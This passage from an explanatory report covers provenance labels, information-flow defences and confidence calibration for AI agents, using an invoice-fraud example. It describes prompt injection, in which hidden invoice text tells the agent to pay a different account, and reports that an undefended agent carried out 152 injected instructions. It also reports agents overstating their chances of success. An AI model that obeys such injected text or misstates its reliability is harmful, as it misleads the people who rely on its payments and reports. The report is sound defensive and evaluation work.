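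(0.01 × 0.10) / (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.98) ≈ 0.001.

The model's approval lowers the risk from one in a hundred to about one in a thousand, so it is evidence in the ordinary sense, even though it comes from a generator.

Romanchuk and Bondar exclude this by definition. Their "validated" rules of inference include mathematical derivations, verified algorithms and axioms of a field, but explicitly exclude a language model's random sampling. They add that calibrating the evaluator cannot solve the problem. But they don't explain why a measured error rate should carry no information, and the sensors they accept as observers also have error rates. The objection therefore defeats the claim that a model's judgement can never strengthen the grounds for a belief.

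Their labelling rule still holds. The second model's approval counts as evidence only because the model was tested, so an auditor has to be able to see that a model gave the approval and where its test results are. A label reading "observation" would hide both. The error rates also apply only in conditions like those of the test, so they may no longer hold after the model is updated or when a fraudster has written an invoice specifically to fool it. And if the agent's own model tends to make the same mistakes as the second model, the second opinion adds less than its error rates suggest.

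### Labels for the three claims on the invoice

He and Yu designed their roles for claims about the agent, its user, and named relationships, but the roles fit the purchasing agent's three claims well enough.

| Claim | Immediate source | Tool class | Role | Original source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier is approved | Company database | Observer | Observed event (the database lists the supplier as approved) | The entry in the database |
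| The invoice is genuine | Second model | Generator | Probabilistic interpretation | The e-mail |
| The account belongs to the supplier | E-mail | Observer | Unverified retrieval | The e-mail |

The last row shows a gap in the tool classes. A tool that reads the mailbox is an observer, since it returns the state of something outside the agent, but it observes only that someone wrote an account number in an e-mail. If the software labelled claims by tool class alone, the fraudster's number would count as an observation. A database row that a language model filled in last year raises a similar problem, because it now looks like any other row. The software therefore needs to assign roles to individual claims as well as classes to tools.

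The last column shows that the second and third claims share their only source, so the second model's approval gives the account number no independent support, however good that model's record is. The database entry is independent of the e-mail, but it covers only the supplier's approval, not the account number. If the company required two independent sources for any new account number, it would not send this payment.

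### Trusted and untrusted data

All these labels help someone who reads the record. A cruder pair, "trusted" and "untrusted", lets software stop an action before it happens. This pair mainly guards against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent is supposed to treat as data. For example, the invoice might contain an instruction in tiny print to pay a different account.

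The defence, called information-flow control, has three steps in the account given by Microsoft's *Information-flow control*. The software labels each piece of data as it comes in, passes the labels on to whatever the agent derives from it, and checks the labels before each tool call. Write *T* for trusted and *U* for untrusted. If the agent derives *z* from *x* and *y*, then

label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*),

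where ⊔ picks the more restrictive of the two labels, so that *T* ⊔ *U* = *U*. A result is trusted only if everything behind it is. Because nobody can tell exactly which parts of its input a language model used, the software gives the model's output the most restrictive label of anything the model has read. One untrusted e-mail in the conversation then makes every later step untrusted.

"Trusted" here means that the system's designers do not expect an attacker to have written the data. Trusted data can still be incorrect, as in an outdated supplier database.

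*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind built at Microsoft. FIDES allows an action with serious consequences only when the decision to take it came from trusted data. To keep untrusted content from influencing those decisions, FIDES replaces it with a placeholder in what the planning model sees. A separate model with no access to tools reads the content and answers questions about it. FIDES can also restrict the answer to yes or no, which makes it hard for an attacker to pass instructions through it.

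A policy for the purchasing agent could also require the account number itself to be trusted. The agent could then pay an account listed in the company database, but not one that appears only in the e-mail. This would stop the fraud even if no one recognised the forgery, but it would also stop payment to an honest supplier who has just changed banks.

### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues measured that loss on AgentDojo, a benchmark with a set of attacks and 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated workplaces. The table gives the percentage of tasks that an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking it.

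| Workplace | Plain agent, no defence | FIDES without checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 50.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 65.0 | 52.5 |
| Slack (messaging) | 93.3 | 63.8 | 47.6 |

Under attack, the plain agent carried out 152 injected instructions, and FIDES with its checks on carried out none. In banking, FIDES lost almost half of the completed tasks. About 34 of the 46 percentage points were lost before the checks were turned on, when the model had to work with placeholders. A stronger model recovers some of this loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks. Both models are old as of December 2026, and current ones would probably lose less.

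Other failures are by design. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but reading the file makes the conversation untrusted, which blocks most banking operations. Paying invoices that arrive by e-mail is the same kind of task. A better model alone would not prevent these failures.

The perfect score against attacks depends on perfect labels. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every data field that at least one attack in the benchmark targets. A company has no list of the fields attackers will target, and a field wrongly marked as trusted would let an attack through. Labels in practice can also be coarse. Microsoft reports that when it and GitHub added experimental labels to GitHub's tool server, they marked files from public repositories as untrusted and files from private ones as trusted. But an employee can paste a stranger's text into a private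 file. FIDES has been part of Microsoft's toolkit for building agents since May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026).

Later systems try to complete more tasks with fewer human approvals. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is told the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. Without human help, this agent completed up to 9 per cent more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which relabels the data as trusted. If an e-mail contains ten errands, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. But a clerk who endorses the fraudster's e-mail makes its account number trusted for every later step, so the record has to show that the trusted label came from the clerk's endorsement.

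Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, make endorsement an explicit operation in a small programming language for agents, so that an auditor can find each one. Their computer-checked proofs show that labels spread correctly in every program written in the language. The proofs matter because label tracking is easy to get wrong. In CaMeL, an earlier defence, they found that a secret could leak through a step that the program skipped, because the software updated labels only for steps that ran. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks on their own agent succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks. Turning those checks on halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed.

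The smallest reported drop in task completion is in *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), whose defence lost at most three percentage points of completed tasks compared with an undefended agent. Li and colleagues argue that labels get lost when data pass through tools whose inner workings the system can't see. PACE therefore records the declared connections between data and tool calls, and checks the effects of each call against what the user asked for. The three-point figure is for a version that can restore a call blocked by the provenance check if the user's request covers that call. Their full guarantee applies to the stricter version, which they did not test. When they switched off parts of the system one at a time, they found that most of the security came from checking effects against the request.

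## Labels for how likely the agent is to be right

Provenance labels can show the accounts department that an account number came only from an e-mail, but not how often payments based on such evidence go wrong. Confidence labels are meant to provide that information. To use one, a reader has to know which event its number refers to and how often the agent has been right when labels gave similar numbers.

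### A claim, a step or the whole task

In the invoice example, "90 per cent" could be the probability that the invoice is genuine, that a single step such as the database query is correct, or that the agent completes the whole task of paying the right supplier the right amount. These probabilities can differ widely. The agent may pay a genuine invoice twice, or it may pay a fraudster even though every tool call works as intended.

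*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) surveys 120 papers and defines success at both levels, with *Y* = 1 if the run achieves its goal and *Y*ₜ = 1 if step *t* succeeds. The task determines *Y*, but *Y*ₜ requires choosing what counts as a successful step. A step can count as successful if it meets its own local goal, such as when the query returns the supplier's entry, or only if the run can still achieve its goal afterwards. An auditor can often check the local goal at once, but nobody can observe during the run whether it can still achieve its goal.

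### Calibration and ranking

A label *c* is calibrated if, for every value *p* it takes,

Pr(*Y* = 1 | *c* = *p*) = *p*.

Suppose the purchasing agent labels 100 decisions 90 per cent and 70 of them succeed. The gap is 20 percentage points. When the labels vary, the expected calibration error (ECE) sorts them into bins, such as 80 to 90 per cent, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ / *n*) · |success rate in bin *m* − average label in bin *m*|,

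where *n*ₘ of the *n* cases fall into bin *m*. The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared distance between each label and what happened:

Brier = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*c*ᵢ − *Y*ᵢ)².

For the 100 decisions, the Brier score is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, and lower is better. If the agent labels all of them 70 per cent instead, the gap disappears and the score falls to 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, but the accounts department still can't tell which 30 payments to check.

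A third measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), captures this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher label than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means the labels do no better than chance, and 1 means every success has a higher label than every failure.

| Labels on the same 100 decisions | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
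|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% on all | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 50, of which 45 succeed, and 50% on the other 50, of which 25 succeed | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

With the labels in the last row, a clerk who checks only the 50 doubtful payments finds 25 of the 30 failures.

Both error measures can mislead. ECE depends on the choice of bins, and small bins inflate it. The Brier score depends on how often the agent succeeds. If the agent succeeds in a share *p* of cases, labeling every case *p* gives a score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when half succeed but about 0.05 when one in twenty does. So a very low Brier score may only mean that the agent nearly always fails and the labels reflect that.

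### Why step confidence does not add up to task confidence

If a task takes twenty steps, each succeeds with probability 98 per cent, and a single failure ruins the task, then the chance of success is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

This holds only if the steps are independent and the agent cannot recover from a failure. If the agent notices every failure and can retry once with the same odds, both attempts at a step fail with probability 0.02² = 0.0004, and the task succeeds about 99 per cent of the time. If all twenty steps depend on the same thing, such as whether the supplier database is up to date, they may all succeed or fail together, in which case the task has a 98 per cent chance of success.

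Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to prove that calibrated step labels are not enough. In a two-step task, each step succeeds with probability one half, so a label of 50 per cent on each is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the labels gives 25 per cent. If both steps succeed on heads, however, the task succeeds half the time. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, it never succeeds. The correct product uses the chance that each step succeeds given that all earlier steps did:

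Pr(*Y* = 1) = ∏ₜ Pr(*Y*ₜ = 1 | all earlier steps succeeded).

Those conditional chances are hard to measure late in a long task, because few runs get that far without an error.

Lin and colleagues measured the effect in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents do chores through text commands. The simulator includes a planner that computes the distance to the goal, and a step counted as correct if it did not increase that distance. For an agent running on Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first twenty steps predicted that 49 per cent of runs would get through them without an error, but 62 per cent did.

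When an agent slightly overstates its confidence at each step, the error compounds. In chains of four separate questions, the confidence labels for individual steps had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.16 to 0.20. Multiplying them to get a label for the whole chain raised the ECE to between 0.36 and 0.53.

Retries also helped less than the arithmetic above suggests. Of the ALFWorld runs with an error, about six in ten got back to where they had been before the first error, but only about one in ten succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the 50-step limit, which the agents used up while undoing their errors.

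### Asking the model

The easiest way to get a confidence label is to give the model the task and a transcript of what the agent has done so far, then ask for its confidence as a percentage. This works even if a company can access the model only through a service that returns text.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested the method on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which asks agents to make substantial changes to existing software. A second agent built on the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success, either before the work began or after reading the finished patch.

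| Model | Actual success | Estimate after reading the patch | AUROC before the work | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The estimates were far too high and barely separated good patches from bad ones. The agents ranked tasks slightly better before seeing a solution, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that reading a plausible patch makes the reviewing agent more confident. In one case the estimate rose from 45 to 82 per cent after the agent read a patch that turned out to fail.

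Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. For the GPT model, the new prompt just lowered every estimate by about the same amount. Fitting a correction curve to the ordinary estimates reduced the ECE further, to 0.01.

Asking an agent for its confidence during a run gives mixed results. Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude's confidence fell in 97 per cent of runs as the work went on, but on average it fell slightly more in successful runs than in failed ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked ten models for an estimate after every tool call on an easier set of programming tasks. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and models that reason at length before answering did no better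 than others. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents on long tasks stated an average confidence of 77 per cent at the halfway point and 65 per cent at the end, but only 31 per cent of the runs succeeded.

Such errors affect which tasks an agent accepts. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of programming contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, with even odds that the model could do the job. The models chose roughly rationally given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so many models accepted work they should have declined. An agent that overestimates its ability will also hand too few invoices to a clerk.

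### Token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that it writes. Software with access to these numbers can score an action without any further model calls. A common score is the geometric mean over the *L* tokens of the action,

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_L)^(1/*L*),

which does not penalise an action merely for being long. The software then combines the scores of all the turns, for example by taking their average or their minimum.

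A high score means that the text was predictable to the model, but predictable text can still be wrong. An agent that copies an account number from an email may give every digit a probability close to 1, even if the account belongs to the wrong person.

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, compared such scores with other methods on 478 tool-use tasks, including customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. The results depended heavily on how they combined turns. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecoms tasks, the product of token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.23 when they used only the first turn and 0.73 when they averaged over all turns. A value of 0.23 means that failures usually scored higher than successes. The samples are small and each figure is uncertain, but an operator who picks the wrong rule could check the wrong runs. In most of their settings,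 asking the model was the best of the methods that need little computation.

### Agreement among repeated runs

If an agent does the same thing every time it attempts a task, that is some evidence that it is doing the task correctly. But it is hard to decide which actions to compare across runs, because the third action in one run may respond to a different situation from the third action in another.

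Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphACM*, run the agent ten times and match the situations it meets. For each situation *v*, they compute *S*ᵥ, the share of pairs of runs that took the same action there. If five runs begin by looking around and the other five go straight to a countertop, 20 of the 45 pairs agree and *S*ᵥ is 0.44. The score for the task is

Σᵥ *n*ᵥ*S*ᵥ / (total number of actions in all runs),

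where *n*ᵥ is the number of runs that reached *v*. A situation that only one run met adds nothing to the sum.

This score had an average AUROC of 0.811 across three models (GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B) and three simulated environments, compared with 0.769 for stated confidence and 0.729 for the best earlier measure of agreement. Ma and colleagues counted a task as a success if at least half of its ten runs succeeded, so the figures show how well each measure predicts whether the agent can usually do the task. They don't show how well the score would identify a single bad run.

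Repeated runs can also agree on a mistake. In WebShop, a simulated online shop where nearly every run searches, clicks, selects options and buys, the AUROC was only 0.64 to 0.72. Some tasks that failed in all ten runs had high agreement. In the invoice case, ten runs would all read the same forged e-mail and might all pay the fraudster.

Bouchard and Chauhan used three extra runs and had a separate model judge whether the runs reached the same outcome. Methods based on agreement between runs often performed best in their comparison, but no family of methods was reliable for every model and every kind of task. Lin and colleagues also point out that repeating a run that sends a message or deletes a file has real effects each time. To test whether its agent handles an invoice consistently without paying it repeatedly, a company would have to stop each run just before the payment or use a copy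 of its systems.

### Features of the whole trajectory

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, start from token probabilities but try to use more of the information in them. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), computes 48 numbers from a finished run. Some describe how confidence changes from step to step, and others how much it varies within a step, how it looked at the first and last steps, and how long the run was. A logistic regression turns the numbers **x** into a probability:

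*c* = σ(**w** · **x** + *b*),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights **w** and the constant *b* come from past runs with known outcomes. A reduced version drops features that do not help. The model is deliberately simple because labelled runs are expensive. On samples of 100 to 400 runs, it had lower and steadier errors than neural networks.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on eight benchmarks with six models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3.1. The table shows results for factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science (GPQA) and very hard questions (Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE).

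| Method | SimpleQA: ECE / AUROC | GPQA: ECE / AUROC | HLE: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121 / 0.655 | 0.454 / 0.593 | 0.656 / 0.614 |
| Last-step token probability, rescaled | 0.071 / 0.698 | 0.139 / 0.610 | 0.436 / 0.628 |
| HTC, reduced | 0.068 / 0.752 | 0.102 / 0.706 | 0.031 / 0.644 |

On HLE, HTC greatly reduced ECE but barely changed AUROC. HTC had learned from labelled runs how rarely the agent succeeds on such questions, while the agent's stated confidence was not adjusted using those runs. The gains on SimpleQA and GPQA are more useful because HTC also got better there at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The correctness labels are also less certain than an ECE of 0.031 suggests, because a language model assigned them and agreed with human experts in only 90 to 95 per cent of the cases checked.

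Being able to read the weights helps with an audit. On GPQA, the start and especially the end of a run mattered most, while on SimpleQA the warning signs were spread over the whole run.

### Internal activations

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally on the way to each token, may contain information about likely failure that never reaches the output. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) describes two ways to extract it. The Action Representation Probe averages the final-layer activations from the end of each action over the run, compresses the result to 64 numbers and feeds these to a logistic regression. Latent Trajectory Dynamics uses 28 features to summarise how far and how steadily the activations move between steps.

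The tests covered three small coding models on interactive tasks in Bash (the command line), SQL (databases) and Python, with at most ten turns each. The baselines were HTC and a calibrated score from token probabilities. The table compares HTC's AUROC with the action probe's.

| Model | Bash: HTC / probe | SQL: HTC / probe | Python: HTC / probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.743 / 0.814 | 0.743 / 0.842 | 0.655 / 0.711 |
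| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.575 / 0.704 | 0.800 / 0.837 | 0.684 / 0.718 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.698 / 0.650 | 0.726 / 0.788 | 0.645 / 0.784 |

Mammen and colleagues report that an internal method had the best AUROC and Brier score in all nine settings, but this holds only if one chooses the better of the two internal methods for each setting after seeing the results. On AUROC, the action probe alone beat HTC in eight of the nine settings, and the other internal method beat HTC in five. The probe's lead is still fairly consistent, and the probe needs no extra model calls while the agent works.

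In the same experiments, one baseline was well calibrated but barely distinguished the tasks the agent solved from those it didn't. For DeepSeek-Coder on Python, the token-probability baseline had an ECE of 0.002, the best of any method, but an AUROC of only 0.52. The agent solved 35.6 per cent of these tasks, and giving every task a label of 35.6 per cent would produce almost exactly the baseline's Brier score of 0.230.

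A company that rents a closed model can't use either method, because it has no access to the activations.

### Training on outcomes

The methods so far leave the agent as it is. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trains the agent itself to state better numbers. With every action, the agent writes the probability *c* that the whole episode will succeed. Once the outcome *Y* is known, each step earns the reward

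1 − (*c* − *Y*)².

If the agent states confidence *c* and its true chance of success is *p*, the expected reward is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)². It is highest when *c* = *p*, so the agent gains nothing by exaggerating. Training uses six attempts at each task and also rewards success, so that the agent doesn't improve its forecasts by becoming worse at the work.

In ALFWorld, four versions of this reward reduced Qwen2.5-7B's ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. The agent still completed about 20 per cent of tasks, but failed episodes last longer than successful ones, so only 5.7 per cent of all steps came from successful episodes. Labelling every step 5.7 per cent would give a Brier score of about 0.054, and the trained agents scored 0.044 to 0.054. Hathidara acknowledges that much of the improvement comes from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds.

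The first three steps of each episode provide better evidence of foresight. The AUROC for these steps rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, while a control agent that learned only to write its confidence in the right format reached 0.708. Among the tenth of these steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49 per cent to between 56 and 66 per cent.

Hathidara then separated two skills that these figures combine: recognising hard tasks and noticing that the current attempt is going badly. In ALFWorld, the gain came from recognising hard tasks. An agent trained this way on invoices might learn that first payments to new suppliers often go wrong, but still not notice that it had misread the current invoice. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the trained agent did become somewhat better at telling good attempts from bad ones early on.

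A separate experiment with recorded runs shows that a high AUROC can reflect how long a run has gone on rather than insight. Training raised the AUROC from roughly chance to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three environments. But a predictor that saw only the step number and output length reached 0.79 to 0.86, and it matched or beat the trained agent in two of the three environments.

### What happens on new tasks

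An accounts department would probably buy a calibrated agent from a supplier that had tested it on other companies' invoices. Zhang and colleagues simulated this situation by fitting HTC on one benchmark and applying it to another without further training.

| Fitted on | Applied to | ECE: fitted on the target / transferred | AUROC: fitted on the target / transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.082 / 0.070 | 0.729 / 0.732 |
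| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.102 / 0.304 | 0.706 / 0.629 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.055 / 0.028 | 0.665 / 0.689 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.031 / 0.504 | 0.644 / 0.645 |

Transfer worked between two sets of factual questions but failed from factual questions to graduate science. In the last row, after the move to HLE, the probabilities were off by 50 points on average, yet they ranked the runs as well as before. Zhang and colleagues attribute this error to a difference in reasoning patterns, but the unchanged AUROC suggests that the agent succeeds much less often on the harder questions and that the 48 features don't show this.

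Fitting on more varied tasks partly helps. On GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, a version of HTC fitted on seven other benchmarks had a lower ECE than one fitted on GAIA itself (0.118 compared with 0.142). But its Brier score was slightly worse and its AUROC was lower (0.647 compared with 0.686), so it was better only at getting the average level right.

There is less evidence about the other two learned methods. Mammen and colleagues fitted and tested each probe in the same environment. Hathidara's "transfer" to TextWorld involved retraining the agent there. Lin and colleagues searched the literature up to July 2026 and found no study of whether a probe trained on factual questions can predict whether actions in long tool-use runs are correct.

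### Overconfidence late in a run

Lin and colleagues also checked how stated confidence changes over a run, using 300 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several documents, and hundreds of ALFWorld episodes. The gaps below, in percentage points, are the stated chance of success minus the actual success rate of the runs still going at that point.

| Model and task | Success rate | Gap early in the run | Gap late in the run |
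|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | +30 | +83 |

Every model was heavily overconfident late in the run, although the late figure for Gemini rests on only 13 estimates. A single overall number can be misleading, because the early and late errors of the two models that began underconfident partly cancel out. For Qwen2.5-32B, a correction fitted to all steps together cut the overall expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Someone who wants to stop a failing run therefore needs calibration figures for each stage.

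As a baseline, Lin and colleagues used a predictor based only on the number of steps taken so far. In ALFWorld, it had an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 0.533 for the model's stated confidence. For Llama-3.1-8B, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.293, so ranking runs by it was worse than ranking them at random. On HotpotQA, where most runs are short, Gemini's stated confidence ranked runs better than the step count did. Which signal is informative depends on the task, so an operator has to measure it for each use.

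Agents' forecasts of their own success were too high in most of these experiments, including the one with Gemini 3.1 Pro in August 2026. None of the experiments covers the strongest models of December 2026, which may be better calibrated. However, more capable models are not always better calibrated. Gemini answered more of the HotpotQA questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B but was worse calibrated on them.

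Operators can correct the average level of the labels with fairly few known outcomes. On HotpotQA, a correction fitted to 25 runs with known outcomes improved the ECE in about three quarters of trials, and one fitted to 200 runs almost always did. More outcomes did not improve the ranking. Correcting the level is harder for an accounts department checking for forged invoices. If one invoice in a hundred is forged, 200 checked payments contain about two frauds, too few to show whether the next invoice should be labelled 99 per cent or 97.

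## Combining labels into one for the whole decision

The accounts department has to either pay an invoice or hold it, so it needs one label for the payment as well as labels for the separate claims. Suppose the purchasing agent gives a confidence of 0.99 that the supplier is approved, 0.95 that the invoice is genuine, and 0.60 that the account belongs to the supplier. Three common rules combine these numbers very differently.

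| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | min(0.99, 0.95, 0.60) | 0.60 |
| Multiplication | 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Average | (0.99 + 0.95 + 0.60) / 3 | 0.85 |

### When every claim must hold

The payment is right only if all three claims are true. That can't be more likely than the account claim on its own, so 0.60 is a ceiling and the average of 0.85 is impossible. There is also a floor. The chances of error are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.40, and even if the errors never coincide they add up to only 0.46, which leaves at least 0.54. For claims with confidences *c*₁ to *c*ₙ,

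max(0, 1 − Σᵢ (1 − *c*ᵢ)) ≤ Pr(all hold) ≤ min *c*ᵢ.

Multiplication is exact if the claims are independent. The weakest-link rule is exact if all the other claims are true whenever the least certain one is. The invoice falls between these cases. Someone who forges an invoice will normally put their own account number on it, so if the account number is correct, the invoice is almost certainly genuine. The probability that both claims are true is therefore about 0.60, and the small separate doubt about the supplier's approval lowers it to 0.594. Either rule is defensible here, but averaging is not.

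The choice of rule matters more when a decision rests on many claims. For the previous section's twenty steps at 98 per cent each, multiplication gives 0.67, the weakest-link rule gives 0.98, and the floor is 0.60. The weakest-link figure is still a valid ceiling, but it is a poor estimate of the chance of success. Lin and colleagues prove a limit on how far multiplication can be wrong, and that limit depends on how strongly the errors are correlated.

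Designers of software that grades an agent's steps face the same choice. *AdaRubric* (2026) describes a grader that can use a weighted average, a geometric mean or the minimum. The minimum is meant for safety-critical tasks in which a single failed step disqualifies the run. If four steps score 5, 5, 5 and 1 out of 5, a plain average gives 4 and the minimum gives 1.

### Multiplication tested on agents

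*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) uses multiplication to estimate whether an agent has completed its task. A language model splits the claim of success into smaller claims that are each necessary and together sufficient. It links each one to steps in the run that support it, undermine it or leave it unverified. A model then separately estimates how likely each of the smallest claims is to be true, and the software multiplies the results.

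In one run, an agent had to enrol an employee in health insurance. The claims about its main objective had confidences of 0.93 to 0.96, but their product was 0.71. Including claims about data integrity and company policy lowered the final figure to 0.58. The agent had succeeded, which is compatible with a 58 per cent chance of success.

The table compares this method with simply asking the same model, Qwen-3.8 27B, how likely the agent was to have succeeded.

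| Benchmark | Success rate | Asking directly: ECE / AUROC | Multiplying claims: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 73% | 0.18 / 0.66 | 0.09 / 0.57 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (office systems) | 39% | 0.49 / 0.60 | 0.13 / 0.62 |
| SkillsBench (long tasks) | 49% | 0.41 / 0.65 | 0.11 / 0.65 |

The probabilities came much closer to the real success rates, but overall they were no better at separating good runs from bad ones. In a separate test, King and colleagues showed the model the graph of claims and asked for one overall estimate, which gave an ECE of 0.35. Estimating the claims separately and multiplying the estimates gave 0.10, so the gain came more from doing this than from the graph.

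Part of that gain may be accidental, because models tend to be overconfident and multiplying many numbers below 1 lowers the result whether or not the independence assumption is true. Multiplying can also lower the result too far. When GPT-5.6 Sol made the estimates, the average label on EnterpriseOps-Gym was 0.15, although 39 per cent of the runs succeeded. The product also depends on how finely the model splits the task. If the model lists the account claim twice in different words, the product for the invoice drops from 0.56 to 0.34, while the minimum stays at 0.60.

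King and colleagues also combined token probabilities across steps, taking either the average or the minimum. The average was better calibrated on SWE-bench Verified, with an ECE of 0.10 compared with 0.34 for the minimum. On EnterpriseOps-Gym the minimum was better, with 0.13 compared with 0.35. The averages were typically between 0.7 and 0.8 and the minimums between 0.4 and 0.5. Each rule therefore looked calibrated on the benchmark where the agents' success rate happened to be near its usual output.

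### When either source would do

Suppose the company also finds the account number in a signed contract. The e-mail and the contract each have a 0.60 chance of being a sound source for the number, and either would suffice. If they are independent, meaning that they share no original source, the chance that at least one is sound is

1 − (1 − 0.60)² = 0.84.

If the "contract" only copies the e-mail's text, they are either both sound or both unsound, and the figure stays at 0.60. Software that can't detect copies will therefore overstate the confidence.

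The 0.84 figure also depends on what 0.60 means. Suppose instead that the account had even odds of being right before anyone checked the sources, and that each source alone would raise this to 0.60. Each source then multiplies the odds by 1.5, and together they give odds of 2.25 to 1, or a probability of 0.69. An auditor can't tell which calculation applies from a record that stores only "0.60".

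A decision can need both kinds of rule. The software would first combine the sources for the account claim, giving 0.84, and then multiply that by the figures for the other two claims, giving 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.84 = 0.79 for the payment. It can do this only if the record shows which claims must all hold and which sources are alternatives.

### The First Principles Framework

*AI-Assisted Engineering Should Track the Epistemic Status and Temporal Validity* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026) applies the weakest-link rule to software design decisions, such as which database to use. Gilda and Gilda worry that AI assistants produce recommendations faster than teams can check them, and that teams later give guesses the same weight as measurements. Their First Principles Framework, which builds on earlier work by Anatoly Levenchuk, puts each claim in one of three layers and limits the claim's score based on its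 layer.

| Layer | What someone has done | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| L0, conjecture | Proposed the claim | 0.35 |
| L1, substantiated | Checked that it is logically consistent with known constraints | 0.75 |
| L2, corroborated | Tested it against evidence | 1.00 |

A second ceiling depends on how rigorous the evidence is, from 0.70 for informal impressions to 1.00 for a formal proof. The claim that a system "felt faster" can therefore score at most 0.70, even if ten colleagues agree. Evidence from a different setting also loses points, for example 0.40 for an outside benchmark. The decision gets the lowest score left after all ceilings and deductions.

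Under these rules, an account number that nobody has checked is a conjecture, so the payment can't score above 0.35, even though the agent scored the account number at 0.60. If a clerk confirms the account number by calling the supplier on a phone number already on file, the claim can move to L2. Someone outside the process that generated a recommendation must also approve it, so that an agent can't build up confidence by citing its own earlier output.

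Every piece of evidence has an expiry date. When that date passes, its score drops to 0.1, and so does the score of any decision that depends on it, unless that score was already lower. The team then has to repeat the test, record a reason for waiting, or withdraw the decision. If the supplier's approval in the database expires at midnight, a payment that scored 0.60 in the evening scores 0.1 the next morning.

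Gilda and Gilda intend 0.1 to mean "we no longer know". But FPF's *Trust & Assurance Calculus (F–G–R with Congruence)*, part of the framework's published specification, defines reliability as how likely a claim is to hold. On that definition, 0.1 means the claim is probably false, but an expired approval doesn't make the supplier 90 per cent likely to be unapproved.

### Whether the weakest link is the right default

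The best argument for the weakest-link rule is practical. Gilda and Gilda describe a decision that rests on a benchmark scored 0.95, vendor documentation scored 0.90 and a traffic forecast scored 0.70. The average is 0.85, which makes the decision look sound, even though the design fails if the forecast is wrong. The minimum is 0.70, which identifies the forecast as the first thing to improve.

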